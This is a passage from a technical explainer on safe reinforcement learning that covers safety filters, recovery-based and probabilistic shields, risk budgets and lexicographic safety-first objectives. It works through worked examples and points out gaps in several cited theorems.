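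A shield restricts what the agent can try, so one might expect the agent to end up with a worse policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their theorem also covers continuous states and uses these definitions:

- The failure set $F$ contains the states that the agent must never enter.
- A safety-critical MDP asks for the highest expected return among policies whose probability of ever entering $F$ is exactly zero.
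- The safe set $\Omega^*$ is the largest set of states outside $F$ in which the agent can stay forever with certainty. In a finite MDP, it is the winning region of the game in which the environment may pick any outcome with positive probability.
- $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions that are certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$.
- A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe proposal with some action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves safe proposals unchanged.
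- The filtered MDP is the environment as the agent experiences it behind the filter, where proposing $a$ results in $\phi(s,a)$.

The theorem applies when a perfect filter exists, training starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the problem and filter don't change over time. The agent then never leaves the safe set, even during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered MDP, if its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered MDP, running it through the same filter gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

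The last claim follows from a simple observation. The filter lets through only safe actions, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing among all proposals is therefore equivalent to choosing among the safe actions:

$$\max_{a \in A} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \big\}.$$

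Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The optimal value $V(s)$ equals the left-hand side in the filtered MDP and the right-hand side in the safety-critical MDP. With a discount factor below 1, each of these equations has only one solution, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

Oh and colleagues conclude that filtering involves no inherent trade-off between safety and performance. They measure performance against the best policy that never fails, so a policy that accepts some risk could still earn more. If flying straight from row 1, column 4 earned a large reward and gusts occurred once in a million steps, a perfect filter would still block that move, and the agent would miss the reward. The theorem's comparison excludes this loss because the designer has already ruled out any risk.

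### Filters that are too cautious or only approximate

The same proof covers an overly cautious filter, which keeps the agent in a set $\Omega$ smaller than $\Omega^*$ but otherwise works perfectly. The equation then holds with fewer allowed actions, and the agent converges to the best policy that stays in $\Omega$. The agent loses no performance if some optimal safe policy never leaves $\Omega$. If the goal lies outside $\Omega$, the agent can never reach it.

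Designers can rarely compute the perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method becomes impractical above about six continuous dimensions, and their simulated car had 40 or more. So they trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, along with a neural network that estimates how safe a state is.

One filter compares the network's estimate with a threshold, and estimation errors let some violations through. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car comes almost to a stop without failing. A stopped car stays safe, so this filter had no violations. It is not a perfect filter, however, because it rejects actions from which a better fallback policy could have recovered. The theorem's proof of safety therefore applies to the second filter, but its proof of optimal return does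 not.

Another option is to learn the filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a filter for each step inside the safe set and penalises it for leaving the set and for making large corrections. Safety and permissiveness are then training objectives, so how safe and permissive the filter is depends on how well the training goes.

Even a perfect filter can slow learning. When actions are continuous, a filter commonly replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the safe limit on a steering angle is 10 degrees, proposals of 15, 40 and 80 degrees all become 10 and earn the same return. An agent that proposes 80 degrees gets no sign that a smaller angle would be better, even if the best angle is 5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

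Training can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The optimal values are the same under mild assumptions, but aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, does more harm when the filter is part of the policy. In that case, the training program computes how the executed action changes with the proposed one, and for proposals far beyond the limit it doesn't change at all.

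A common remedy is to penalize the agent in proportion to the size of the correction. This doesn't change the highest achievable return, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action directly. With suitable remedies, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of tests.

### Shields that rely on a backup policy

A classical shield classifies every state in advance, while a shield with a backup policy checks at each step whether the system could still return to safety. The second kind needs a simple controller that the designer trusts and a set of states $X_{\text{inv}}$ in which this controller keeps the system safe forever. For a pole balanced on a cart, $X_{\text{inv}}$ might be a small range of angles and speeds around the upright position.

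Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use the following procedure:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then followed the backup controller for $N$ steps.
3. If the predicted path stays within the safety limits and ends in $X_{\text{inv}}$, the system executes the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

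The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from past transitions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The shield computes an ellipsoid of likely positions around each predicted state. It requires every ellipsoid to lie within the safety limits and the last one to lie in $X_{\text{inv}}$.

If the recovery plan at step $t$ fails with probability at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$, the probability that the run fails is at most the sum of the tolerances. A tolerance of 0.0001 per step keeps a 1,000-step run safe with probability at least 0.90. For runs of unlimited length, the tolerances have to shrink over time, as in $\varepsilon_t = 6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$, which adds up to $\varepsilon$.

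The ellipsoids appear too small for this bound, because their width comes from a one-dimensional normal distribution. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the width is 3.72 standard deviations. An ellipse of that width around a two-dimensional prediction misses the true state with probability about 0.001, and the plan has to succeed at all $N$ steps.

The theorem also assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects, that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, and that prediction errors roughly follow a normal distribution. Calibration is poor at the start, when the model has seen little data, and Goodall and Belardinelli report violations during that period. The theorem therefore guarantees a high probability of safety only once the model is accurate.

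The designer must also supply the backup controller and $X_{\text{inv}}$ before training, which requires some knowledge of how the system behaves. If $X_{\text{inv}}$ is small, the shield intervenes often. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright but the learned policy never controlled it.

In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli also learn the backup policy. One policy pursues reward, and the other minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. As in a classical shield, an automaton tracks the rule. The shield executes a proposed action if the probability of a later violation is below $\varepsilon_t$ when the backup policy takes over right after that action. Recovery RL, an earlier method, instead bases this probability on the reward-seeking policy continuing to act under the shield, so it may block actions from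 which the backup policy could have recovered.

In their safety theorem, they claim that the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$ if the tolerances add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below $\varepsilon$. But the tolerances and this initial risk can together exceed $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a backup policy whose first action has a risk of 0.0099 meets the second condition. If the shield then accepts an action with a risk of 0.0015, the total is about 0.0114. To keep the total within $\varepsilon$, the designer has to include the initial risk in the same budget as the tolerances.

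The method has three versions for small, finite environments, which differ in how the shield obtains the risk of an action.

| Version | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | known transition probabilities | at the first step of training |
| Model-based | transition probabilities estimated from experience | after enough visits to every state-action pair |
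| Model-free | risk learned directly from experience | when the estimates have converged |

All three assume that a dangerous action reveals its risk within some finite number of steps $H^*$. For the model-based version, the required number of visits to each state-action pair grows as

$$\Big(\frac{H^*}{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2\, |S|\, \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than the tolerance per step, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that an estimate is wrong. With 100 states, $H^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 10 billion. The pairs also include the actions that the shield should block, so the proof applies only after the agent has taken each dangerous action many times. A designer who cannot allow that has to provide the transition probabilities in advance.

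## Shields that allow a limited probability of harm

A strict shield blocks every action that carries any risk, so it is useless in tasks where every useful action carries some. A probabilistic shield can allow such actions, but small risks add up over a run, and a shield observes only the run that happens.

### Testing each action separately

A δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the lowest probability it can still achieve after taking action $a$ there. The shield allows $a$ if

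$$\delta\, Q(s,a) \le V(s),$$

where the designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that actions that each pass this test can together exceed an overall limit. In its example, an agent makes two decisions in a row. Each time, it chooses between a harmless action and a risky one that causes an accident with probability 0.1. A final step then has an unavoidable accident risk of 0.1. The total accident probability is 0.10 if the agent takes no risky action, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes two. If the limit is 0.2, the agent can therefore take one risky action but not two.

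At each decision, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.10 to 0.19. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows both risky actions, and the total risk exceeds the limit. If $\delta$ is above 0.53, the shield blocks both, although the agent could have taken one without exceeding the limit. No value of $\delta$ allows exactly one, because the test compares the same two numbers each time. To allow exactly one, a shield has to keep track of whether the agent has already taken a risky action.

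The test can also fail on a single action. If the safest action has a risk of 0.10 and the limit is 0.10, a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ still allows an action with a risk of 0.14. If the safest action has no risk, $V(s)$ is zero and the shield blocks every action with any risk. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between $Q$ and $V$, but the risks still accumulate. An allowance of 0.01 per step permits an accident probability of about 0.63 over 100 steps.

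Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related test when the transition probabilities are unknown. They estimate the probabilities from a fixed set of recorded runs and put an interval around each estimate. The shield allows an action only if some policy could still reach a target state safely with at least a required probability, even under the worst values in those intervals. The designer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

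If the data contain an action $N$ times in a given state, and each interval may be wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\epsilon)/(2N)}$. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$, 1,000 observations give a margin of 0.07, and about 50,000 give a margin of 0.01. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk, which keeps the calculation manageable. In the two-decision example, a required success probability of 0.80 would allow both risky actions, even with exact probabilities. Each action leaves a success probability of 0.81 from that point on, but the whole run succeeds with a probability of only 0.729.

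### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the limit on the probability of harm and leave unchanged any policy that already stays within it. When the limit is zero, a strict shield does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

Suppose a fair coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room offers a harmless action and a harmful one, which always causes an accident. The probability of an accident must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room has an accident probability of 0.5, which is within the limit. If it would choose the harmful action in both rooms, an accident is certain, so a safe shield has to interfere in at least one of them.

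Suppose the shield interferes in the left room. The only information it has at that moment is the coin toss and the proposed action, and both would be the same if the agent were one that acts harmlessly in the right room. The shield therefore interferes with that agent too, even though that agent's accident probability is only 0.5. The same argument applies if the shield interferes in the right room. For other limits, the proof adds a random step that can end the run before the toss.

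The problem is that the limit covers all possible runs, including the agent's behaviour in rooms it never enters in a given run. The theorem would not apply to a program able to inspect the whole policy, because it could calculate the total accident probability in advance. During training, the program would have to repeat that calculation after every update.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

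Since both aims are out of reach together, Heck and colleagues construct shields that each weaken one of them. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken compared with the safest behaviour:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q(s_k,d_k) - V(s_k)\big].$$

Here $h_k$ is the run up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability, $d_k$ is the set of action probabilities the agent uses at that step, and $Q(s_k,d_k)$ is the average of $Q$ weighted by those probabilities. The shield allows the agent's choice as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus $V(s_0)$. If a choice would raise the total above that bound, the shield replaces it with the safest actions.

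In the two-decision example, the shield allows $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.10$ of added risk. The first risky action adds 0.09 and the second would add 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. In the coin-toss example, the harmful action adds exactly 0.5 in either room. The optimistic shield allows it in both because the calculation counts no extra risk in the other room.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as riskily as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the riskiest possible behaviour, and allows a risky action only when this total is large enough. In the two-decision example, the worst-case probability of harm is 0.271, which is 0.071 above the limit. The shield blocks the risky action at the first decision because the total is still zero. Avoiding that action adds 0.081, which is more than the 0.071 needed, so the shield allows the risky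 action at the second decision. In the coin-toss example, it allows neither harmful action.

A shield is saturated if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For the coin toss, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. A saturated shield can also allow the action with probability up to $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. All of these shields use up the limit exactly, so someone has to decide how to divide the allowed risk between the rooms.

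| Shield | Treatment of branches outside the current run | Keeps every policy within the limit | Leaves every safe policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | ignores them | no | no |
| Optimistic | safest possible behaviour | no | yes |
| Pessimistic | riskiest possible behaviour | yes | no |
| Saturated | a fixed allowance for each branch | yes | no, but allows as much as safety permits |

The paper's conclusion lists the optimistic shield among those with guaranteed safety, but the theorem for that shield guarantees only that, at every point in a run, some safe policy would have made the same choices so far.

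Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but in general they have no algorithm that computes one. Instead, they work towards one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's proposals. For each proposal, they calculate the accident probability of the riskiest policy that the shield would allow if the proposal were added, and they add it if this probability stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because accepting an unimportant risk early can leave no room for a valuable one later.

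The same procedure works while the agent is running, as long as the shield changes only between runs. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it in the next run. Changing the shield within a run would break the guarantee. In the coin-toss example, a run that goes left would add the left harmful action to the initial shield, and a run that goes right would add the right one. Each addition is safe by itself, but an agent under this rule would cause an accident whichever way the coin falls.

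### How these shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The tasks had between 15 and about 87,000 states, and each was combined with three agents and three limits. The table shows the smaller drone task with an agent that pursued only reward and a limit of 0.2.

| Shield | Accident probability | Share of actions allowed |
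|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0.000 | 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 21% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 24% |

Without a shield, this agent's accident probability was 0.240, so the additive δ-shield and the optimistic shield had essentially no effect. Under a limit of 0.01, the optimistic shield let the accident probability reach 0.161. The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed almost only the safest actions in all four tasks. The ordinary δ-shield also allowed only the safest actions, because each task had a policy that could avoid all accidents.

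The shields built from proposals did best overall among the safe ones, but they work well only if the agent repeats itself, because they evaluate each choice together with the whole history that led to it. An agent that acts at random rarely produces the same history twice. With the random agent in this drone task, even a million logged steps left the shield no more permissive than one that allows only the safest actions. A shield without memory learned more from the same data because it pools all visits to a state.

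### A risk budget as part of the state

Another way around the impossibility theorem is to make the agent declare in advance how much risk it will take on each branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to every state. This is a budget, the highest accident probability that the agent may still incur from there. It starts at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and also a budget $q'(s')$ for every state it could reach next. The shield enforces two conditions:

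$$\sum_{a} \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q, \qquad q'(s') \ge V(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The left-hand condition keeps the average of the new budgets from exceeding the old budget. The other ensures that the agent never enters a state with less budget than the safest behaviour there needs. $V$ is 1 for an unsafe state, so an accident always takes a full unit of budget.

These conditions keep the accident probability within the limit because the average budget over all runs never grows, no budget is negative, and every run with an accident reaches a budget of 1. The share of runs with an accident therefore cannot exceed the starting budget.

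In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before the toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which permits the harmful action only on the left, or assign 0.5 to each, which permits the harmful action half the time in either room. The shield no longer relies on a guess about what the agent would have done in the other room, because each room's budget limits what the agent can do there.

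In the two-decision example, an agent with a budget of 0.2 that takes the first risky action has at most $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.111$ left if it survives. The second risky action needs 0.19, so the agent can no longer choose it with certainty. If the agent avoids the first risky action, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that bases its choices on the current state and budget is safe, including during training. With exact values of $V$, the best such policy also achieves as high a return as any policy within the limit. In practice they compute a close upper bound on $V$, and the return approaches the optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy stays below the limit by a margin. Ordinary value iteration, which refines estimates of $V$ in repeated passes, is unsuitable because it approaches $V$ from below and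 so underestimates the danger.

The method requires the transition probabilities of everything that matters for safety, but no prior knowledge of rewards. In a version of Pac-Man, for example, the safety calculation covered the positions of the agent and the ghost and ignored the coins. That left more than 100,000 states, which was still feasible. The extra number makes the learning problem larger, and strict limits can slow learning further. In two tasks where the agent had to get past lava with an accident probability of at most 0.01, an unshielded agent found the short, dangerous path almost at once, while the shielded agent took much longer to find a safe one.

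### The three routes: limiting actions or limiting mixtures

In the three-route example, suppose the shield allows a route only if its accident probability is at most 0.05. It blocks C, so the robot chooses B and earns 6, compared with 6.67 for the constrained optimum. Here the limit on each action also limits the whole run, because the robot makes only one choice.

The lost reward comes from judging routes one at a time. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier two-action problem, where the optimal policy meets a cost limit of 0.5 by choosing each action half the time. A classical shield rules out this mixture because it blocks the costlier action. Requiring every run to stay within the limit also rules it out.

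Their own shield therefore judges the agent's action probabilities as a whole. If the expected cost $t$ of the proposed mixture exceeds the budget $x$, the shield blends in the safest action, whose cost is $m$. Without discounting, the weight of the safest action is

$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - m}.$$

Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the robot proposes always taking C. Then $\lambda = (0.10 - 0.05)/(0.10 - 0.01) = 5/9$. The robot takes A with probability $5/9$ and C with probability $4/9$, which is the optimal mixture, and earns 6.67. If it proposes always taking B, the shield changes nothing. A designer who would object to any use of C should limit individual actions. If only the average probability of harm matters, a shield on mixtures gives a higher reward.

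### Budgets without a model

PROSH needs no model of the environment. Alongside the main policy, it trains a backup policy that tries to keep cost as low as possible, and a neural network that estimates the lowest achievable cost of each action. The shield uses these estimates in place of the true values. If the largest error of the estimates is $\Delta$ and the discount factor for costs is $\gamma$, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

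$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.05 in a single state is enough for this bound to allow an excess of 10. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used cost limits of 5 and 10 in their tests, so the theorem guarantees little unless the estimates are very accurate in every state, which is least likely early in training. They suggest starting with a smaller budget as a safety margin.

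The proof of optimality covers only deterministic environments. In a random environment, PROSH gives each possible next state its minimum budget plus the same surplus, so the agent cannot choose how to divide its budget among them. Suppose the harmful action in the coin-toss example earns 10 in the left room and nothing in the right. An agent that can put its whole budget on the left room takes the harmful action there every time and earns 5 on average. Under PROSH, both rooms receive 0.5, so the agent takes the harmful action in the left room only half the time and earns 2.5 on average.

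In six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per task, PROSH kept the cost under the limit from the start in both tasks with a speed limit. In both tasks where the robot had to circle inside a boundary, the cost fell below the limit after a few training steps. In the two tasks with a goal among hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across training runs extended above it. These results are much better than one would expect from the bound, but they are not a guarantee.

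Some safety rules contain one probability inside another. *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, gives the example of a rule that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent must always remain in states from which it can avoid accidents forever with probability at least 0.6. A state that fails the inner requirement might be one where a human should take over, and the outer requirement limits the probability of ever reaching such a state to 0.1.

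The SC2 algorithm extends the budget idea by storing a separate probability for each part of the rule. Before training, it computes which combinations of these probabilities some policy can achieve from each state. If the agent proposes a combination outside this set, the algorithm blends the proposal with a safe one until the result is allowed. The paper proves that the agent obeys the rule throughout training and that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as any policy that obeys the rule. Like the original budget method, SC2 needs the safety-relevant transition probabilities in advance. The experiments used four simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man task with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states.

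### Probabilistic logic shields

A probabilistic logic shield needs no transition probabilities, but it also sets no limit on the total risk. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, describe how it works. The designer writes safety rules as a logic program, for example that moving into an occupied cell is unsafe. Sensors or neural networks supply the probability that a given cell is occupied. From these, the program calculates $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$, the probability that an action is safe in the current state, and the shield reweights the policy:

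$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

An action certain to be unsafe gets probability zero, and the others lose probability according to their risk. The formula is differentiable, so a training algorithm can take the shield into account when adjusting the policy.

In the three-route example, the reweighting has little effect. A robot that chooses the three routes equally often has an accident probability of 0.053, and the shield lowers it to 0.052. A robot that always takes C continues to do so, because multiplying the probability of C by 0.90 and then dividing by 0.90 leaves it at 1. Training for reward therefore leads to C, with an accident probability of 0.10. The designer can prevent this only by adding a penalty or a limit.

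The standard version also considers only the next action. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave too little room to brake when the light turns red. The logic program could represent later steps, but the designer would then have to supply the transition probabilities after all, and the calculation would need much more computation. Ascari and colleagues' method instead learns from experience how safe longer manoeuvres are.

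## Lexicographic objectives that put safety before reward

A lexicographic objective ranks goals in order of priority, here with expected cost first and expected return as the tie-breaker, so the designer doesn't have to choose a number before training, as penalties, cost limits and risk budgets require. In the three-route example, the robot takes route A and earns 4 because every other policy has an accident probability above 0.01. It would still take route A if the reward for route B were 1,000.

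A lexicographic objective gives each policy a list of values in order of priority. The better of two policies is the one with the higher value in the first entry where their lists differ. For safety, the list is $(-J_C, J_R)$.

### Preferences that no single number can represent

Utility theory studies which preferences have a numerical form. The agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of a single number exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

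- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, it likes $p$ at least as much as $r$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if $q$ ranks between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

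Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences can be represented numerically without the Continuity axiom, but each outcome may then need a list of numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically. His theorem does not determine how long the list is.

Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two numbers are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an unsafe outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Suppose a drone's operator prefers an on-time delivery to a late one, and a late one to a crash. Continuity requires some lottery between an on-time delivery and a crash to be as good as a late delivery. Under Safety First, every such lottery with a chance of a crash is worse than the late delivery, and the one with no chance of a crash is better, so none is equally good.

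If the preferences satisfy the other three axioms, and Continuity holds among safe outcomes, each safe outcome has the utility $(0, u)$ and each unsafe outcome has $(-1, 0)$. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is then minus its accident probability. In tasks with several steps, a reward counts only if the run stays safe to the end. In the three-route example, the robot keeps its reward after an accident. Under these axioms it would lose that reward, so the expected rewards would fall from 4, 6 and 10 to 3.96, 5.7 and 9, but the robot would still choose A.

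No single score can rank every combination of an accident probability and a reward between 0 and 1 while always putting safety first. If one could, the scores for each accident probability would span an interval, from the score for reward 0 to the score for reward 1. These intervals could not overlap, because a lower accident probability always ranks higher. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers.

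A penalty has the same problem. To make the robot prefer A to a route with a reward of 10 and an accident probability of $0.01 + \epsilon$, the penalty must exceed $6/\epsilon$, which is 600 if $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and 6 million if it is 0.000001. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, with only the three original routes, any penalty above 66.7 works.

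One number is also enough if the agent only has to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. The designer can compress every reward to between 0 and 1 and add 1 for permitted actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a compressing function to give permission priority over an agent's own values, and notes that a forbidden action only has to score below the best permitted one.

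### One deterministic policy for every starting state

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite MDP with a lexicographic objective has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest return among those with the lowest achievable cost.

CMDPs lack this property because a cost limit violates Independence as well as Continuity. In the earlier depot example, adding a second depot changed the best policy at the first. Adding it mixes every option at the first depot with the same third lottery, so under Independence the best policy there should have stayed the same. With a lexicographic objective, the robot takes A from the first depot whether or not the second exists.

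The proof assumes a discount factor below 1 for every objective. The paper's safety objective is an undiscounted accident probability, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The conclusion still holds in a finite MDP with discounted rewards, because an agent that picks a lowest-risk action in every state achieves the lowest possible risk from every state, and maximizing reward over those actions is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions.

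### Filtering actions by one objective after another

The value-based method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* learns a separate function $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective, which estimates the future total for that objective after action $a$ in state $s$. Costs count as negative rewards. The agent starts with the set $\Delta_0$ of all actions and shortens it once per objective:

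$$\Delta_i(s) = \big\{ a \in \Delta_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \big\}.$$

The agent then picks at random from the remaining actions. The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because two learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. When the agent updates its reward estimates, it assumes that its later actions will also pass the safety filter. Otherwise the estimates would include rewards that it could earn only by acting unsafely.

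The paper proves that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. The environment has finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
4. The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
5. The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, for every objective and state.

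The paper calls the last condition "quite strong", because a designer generally cannot know that difference beforehand. As printed, the condition also excludes exact ties on safety, which are the only cases where reward affects the choice. If two actions are equally safe, the smallest difference is zero, and no positive tolerance is below it. The proof appears to need only a tolerance smaller than the smallest nonzero difference.

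Letting the tolerance shrink to zero does not fully solve the problem. If it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the filter may permanently exclude one of two equally safe actions. The paper predicts that a slowly shrinking tolerance will work in practice but does not prove it.

The paper proves that, for any fixed tolerance $\tau$, the policy's eventual loss on the safety objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 can raise the expected cost by up to 0.1. The same bound limits how far the return can fall below that of the lexicographic optimum. No such bound exists for a third objective, because loosening the filters for the first two can change the available actions arbitrarily.

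Condition 4 means the agent also tries unsafe actions, so the guarantee covers only the final policy. A safe final policy may still be useless. In one grid task, the value-based agent was the safest of those tested but earned no reward.

### A Lagrangian method that learns its limit

The same paper also describes a version for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. It first reduces expected cost as far as it can. If the lowest cost it reaches is $\hat c$, it then solves

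$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \hat c + \tau.$$

This is a constrained problem, and the method solves it with a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike in an ordinary CMDP, training determines the limit. In the three-route example, the method would find a lowest accident probability of 0.01 and then maximize reward while keeping that probability at or below $0.01 + \tau$. The tolerance $\tau$ leaves some room below the limit, as Slater's condition requires.

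Minimising cost completely before turning to reward would be slow, so the method runs all its updates at once. It learns fastest from cost, more slowly from reward, and adjusts the multiplier slowest of all. In the limit, this gives the same result as finishing each stage before starting the next.

The method inherits the convergence guarantee of the algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum for one objective, the lexicographic version finds only a local lexicographic optimum, and the learned limit may be too high. For example, if training stalls at an accident probability of 0.05, the method treats 0.05 as the best achievable level and maximises reward subject to that.

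### Why thresholded methods fail

Gabor and colleagues' method treats all values above a threshold as equal. The threshold is an absolute requirement, such as arriving within 30 minutes.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) show that learning with such thresholds can fail on simple tasks. In their maze, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. The first objective gives a reward only when the agent reaches the goal.

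Suppose the reward for entering the goal is 1, the threshold is also 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An action that enters the goal is worth 1 and meets the threshold. One step earlier, the best action is worth only 0.9, so no action meets the threshold, and the agent considers only the goal and walks straight over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action from which the goal is still reachable is worth 1, including bumping into a wall. All of these actions meet the threshold, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

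Accepting any action whose value is within a fixed distance of the best one can fail too. Two steps from the goal, moving towards it is worth 0.9, and bumping into a wall once first is worth 0.81. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.09 may bump into the wall and then face the same choice again. It can repeat this forever, avoiding all bad tiles but losing the entire 0.9, which equals the bound $\tau/(1-\gamma)$.

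The usual recursive equation for values does not hold for thresholded objectives, because whether an agent still needs to improve on the first objective may depend on what it has already collected, which the current state does not include.

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy's parameters directly. It improves the most important objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then moves to the next. Each update must point in a direction that also improves the objectives already satisfied. The designer sets a maximum angle, below 90 degrees, between the update and each earlier objective's gradient, because a step of finite length at right angles to the gradient can still reduce that objective.

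They prove that small enough updates never reduce a satisfied objective if all objectives are smooth, concave functions of the parameters, a condition that generally does not hold for neural networks. In the maze task described above, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes, compared with 7 of 10 when avoiding bad tiles was the first priority and speed the second.

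### Continuous actions, known models and recorded data

The filter above compares every action with the best one, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, draw candidate actions from a policy already trained on the more important task. They reject any candidate whose value for that task is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best. For two tasks, the combined value is

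$$Q(s,a) = \ln c(s,a) + Q_2(s,a),$$

where $c$ is 1 for an acceptable action and 0 otherwise. Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and $\ln 0$ is minus infinity, acceptable actions keep their value for the second task and the agent never takes the others.

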